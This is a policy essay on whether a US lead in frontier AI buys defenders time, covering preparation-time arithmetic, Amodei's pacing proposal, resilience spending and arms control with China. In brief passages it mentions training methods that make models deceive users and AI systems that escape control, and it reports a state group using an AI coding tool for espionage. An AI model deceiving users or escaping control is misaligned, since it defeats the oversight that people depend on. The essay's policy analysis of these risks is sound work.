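A defender of racing can argue that mitigation needs a lead, whereas critics tend to treat the two as competing uses of resources. The defender's reason is that somebody has to see a danger before anyone can prepare for it. Anthropic could help defenders search for software flaws in April 2026 because it had Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. On this view, a seven-month lead is valuable mainly for the warning it gives.

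### Preparation time

*Preparation time* is the period in which defenders can use or study a new capability before attackers generally have it. AISI bases the idea on the capability gap between closed and open-weight models. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so once open-weight models catch up, attackers will have today's frontier abilities without those safeguards. Until then, defenders with access to the closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses.

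The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that the best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. To keep such an ability from terrorists forever, a government would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because ordinary soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that even those controls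 took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

Toner's buffer starts once experts can clearly forecast a dangerous ability, which is earlier than the start of AISI's preparation time. She thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens has already begun, because OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. She suggests stockpiling protective equipment, working on a universal flu vaccine, and teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face.

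A country can do most of this without being ahead in AI. A hospital in Portugal, for example, can prepare with an American model if the model's developer gives it access. The claim that mitigation needs a lead is strongest for dangers that only the newest models reveal, such as previously unknown software flaws. Even then, mitigation only requires that someone friendly has the lead.

### Protective technology first

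If time is short, the order in which technologies arrive matters. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to technologies that make a dangerous technology safer or replace it. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants technology to advance quickly, especially technology that improves defense.

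Post-quantum cryptography is a good example, because engineers designed it before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break the old codes. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg also imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before crossing oceans, which would have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

It is often hard to tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would "make war impossible". In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft, which gave the United States one of the longest leads that anyone has held over the Soviet Union.

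Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear bombs would be far more destructive than ordinary ones because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is harder for general-purpose technologies such as AI. A model that finds flaws in browsers can help both attackers and defenders, so who gets it first may matter more than what kind of model it is. Some defenses also depend on the dangerous technology. The defenders who used Mythos Preview needed a model that could build exploits, so slower development would have delayed their repairs as well as the danger.

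### When the repair takes longer than the lead

Suppose an American model gains a dangerous ability in month 0, China matches it in month 7, and defenders need 12 months to repair the systems at risk. The lag is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, and the repair time is invented. Then

months of exposure = month when defenders start + repair time − lag

If defenders start at once and need 12 months to repair every system, a country with a 7-month lead is exposed for 5 months. If they repair systems at a steady rate, 42 percent of the systems are still vulnerable when China catches up.

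| Change | Repair ends | China catches up | Months of exposure | Systems still vulnerable when China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 7 | 5 | 42% |
| Defenders start two months late | Month 14 | Month 7 | 7 | 58% |
| Lag grows to 10 months | Month 12 | Month 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Defenders start three months early | Month 9 | Month 7 | 2 | 17% |
| Repair takes 9 months | Month 9 | Month 7 | 2 | 22% |
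| Lag of 9 months, start one month early, repair takes 10 months | Month 9 | Month 9 | 0 | 0% |

A month gained in any of these ways shortens the exposure by a month, but the remedies differ in other ways. A longer lag gives every defender more time, including those who are slow to act, but it can end in a day if someone steals the model's weights.

How early defenders can start depends on companies and governments. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it, so trusted defenders might have started sooner, although each additional user makes a leak more likely. Governments can accidentally delay defenders such as hospitals and banks when they restrict a model to keep it from attackers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that a June letter from the Commerce Department led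 Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release.

Faster repair is probably the most durable remedy because, like crypto-agility, it will still be useful when the next danger appears. It also helps against criminals, who may get the ability before or after China does. But it requires thousands of organizations to change how they work, and Toner concedes that this may be extremely difficult for operators of critical infrastructure. She also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which might leave almost no buffer.

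The leader can also waste its preparation time by racing further. Suppose American companies create a new danger every seven months and China catches up to each one seven months later. Each danger takes 12 months to repair, and only one American team can do the work. The team would finish the first repair five months after China catches up, the second ten months after and the third fifteen months after. The delay would stay at five months if new dangers appeared only once a year, or if there were a second team, so both slowing the race and adding engineers would help.

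Some supporters of racing would rather rely on staying ahead. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". Toner agrees that this can work to some extent, for example if defenders use the newest model to stop attacks that use an older one. But it protects only those who are using the newest model, and a small water company may not be.

### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

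Amodei argued in 2025 that a temporary lead might become a durable one. He still wants democracies to stay ahead, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he now wants AI development to slow enough to manage the risks. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and hold back models whose abilities exceed their safeguards.

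Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The newsletter writer Michael Parekh adds that the government could stop a company from training a model even for internal use. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei would rather base limits on a model's capabilities than cap computing power, because capability limits reward companies for making models safer.

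Anthropic has started with a wait of only 14 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models' weights from theft and improve alignment. Better security protects the lag, and testing models before release could let defenders start earlier.

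However, waiting may leave less time to prepare for the next ability, even though it does not shorten the time for one that American models already have. If each wait delayed the next American model by its full length and China did not slow down at all, three waits of 75 days would use up a seven-month lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because engineers could do other work while they waited, and Chinese companies that distill American models would also get the new ones later. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's answer, which is that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as chip controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

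David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that Anthropic can easily absorb the fixed cost of compliance, but that the plan does not work for the many businesses that build small custom models. In a hypothetical case where audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by exempting models below a certain level of ability. They would have to set that level carefully, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

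*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, as Anthropic's delay shows. But Amodei points out that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company with a three-month lead loses nearly half of it by waiting six weeks. A law would make its American competitors wait too, but it would not bind Chinese companies, so the United States would face the same problem Anthropic faces now.

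Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's role for a different reason. Anthropic is winning the commercial race, so Karpf does not think its chief executive should decide how fast everyone develops AI. Mowshowitz criticizes the company's strategy of leading the field to set an example on safety, because its competitors then race to build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively. Mowshowitz's criticism also applies to countries. If American racing makes China speed up too, as Arbel and Tokson expect, the dangers will arrive sooner and the United States may not gain any time to prepare.

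### Resilience as the neglected defense

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on the speed of AI development. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defenses. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they want institutions to use it to reform themselves. They think organizations change more slowly than AI does, which limits how quickly AI can transform society. The same slowness makes a 12-month repair plausible.

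Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues reached a similar view two years earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling who develops and receives advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They recommended adaptation in addition to these controls.

Resilience may be getting less neglected. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. That is only a twentieth of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025 for Stargate, a single program to build data centers. Both figures are promises, and Dodge and Hochberg note that spending on Stargate has fallen well behind the announcement. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that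 American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. Some may be adding new weaknesses while they repair old ones.

### Sharing defenses with a rival

Giving defenses away is a very old idea. During China's Warring States era, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand sieges and helped those under attack, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. Danzig's proposal that the United States help its opponents keep control of their own systems aims more narrowly to prevent accidents that would hurt both sides.

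A government can decide which technologies to share with a rival by asking whether it would be worse off if the rival made full use of them. *Permissive action links*, locks that open only with a code, make nuclear weapons harder for a rogue officer to use but no more destructive, so an American president would have little reason to fear them on Russian warheads. Civilian nuclear technology is riskier to share. The Atoms for Peace program, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, gave countries nuclear knowledge and training for peaceful uses, and some of it ended up in weapons programs.

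AI safety methods can resemble either case. A warning that a certain training method makes models deceive their users mostly prevents accidents. A technique that makes an AI system follow orders more reliably also prevents accidents, but could make a Chinese drone swarm more effective. Sharing a safety method also doesn't guarantee that the recipient will use it. The US military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons and was slow to adopt them, and Sandberg mentions a claim that it deliberately set some of the codes to all zeros.

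Sandberg expects that putting protective technology first will fail where one side's gain is the other's loss. Cooperation is therefore most promising against dangers that threaten both sides, such as pandemics, criminals and AI systems that escape control. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he praises the White House for steps toward a hotline the two countries can use to report AI incidents.

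### Whether to rely on an agreement with China

Dodge and Hochberg think that an arms control agreement on AI would mainly hurt the United States. They expect China to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. Because China is behind, it would benefit from any rule that slows the leader. Compliance would also be hard to inspect, since the same model can draft legal briefs and fraudulent emails. In July 2025, China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Less than four months later, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. About four of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

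Their point about inspection is strong for ordinary software but weaker for training frontier models, which may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Sandberg finds that bans work better when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment. Toner thinks controls built into the chips could be a promising way to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, though she says they need much more technical work.

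An agreement can also be useful when someone breaks it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the ban on biological weapons probably reduced their influence greatly, despite the huge secret Soviet program. Hardly any government has admitted to having them since, and scientists could not work on them openly. The argument is reasonable but hard to prove. Governments may also have avoided these weapons because they found them unreliable, and a count of admissions would miss secret programs.

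Using the timeline as a rough guide, suppose both countries stop developing more capable models for six months, just after an American model gains the dangerous ability. If China complies, it catches up in month 13 instead of month 7, one month after defenders finish their 12-month repair. The United States also keeps its seven-month lead, so an equal pause does not favor the follower. If China cheats, it catches up in month 7 and the United States is exposed for five months, as it would have been without an agreement, but the American lead in the next capability shrinks from seven months to one. A six-week pause would leave a lead of about five and a half months if China cheated, and would still give defenders six more weeks if it complied.
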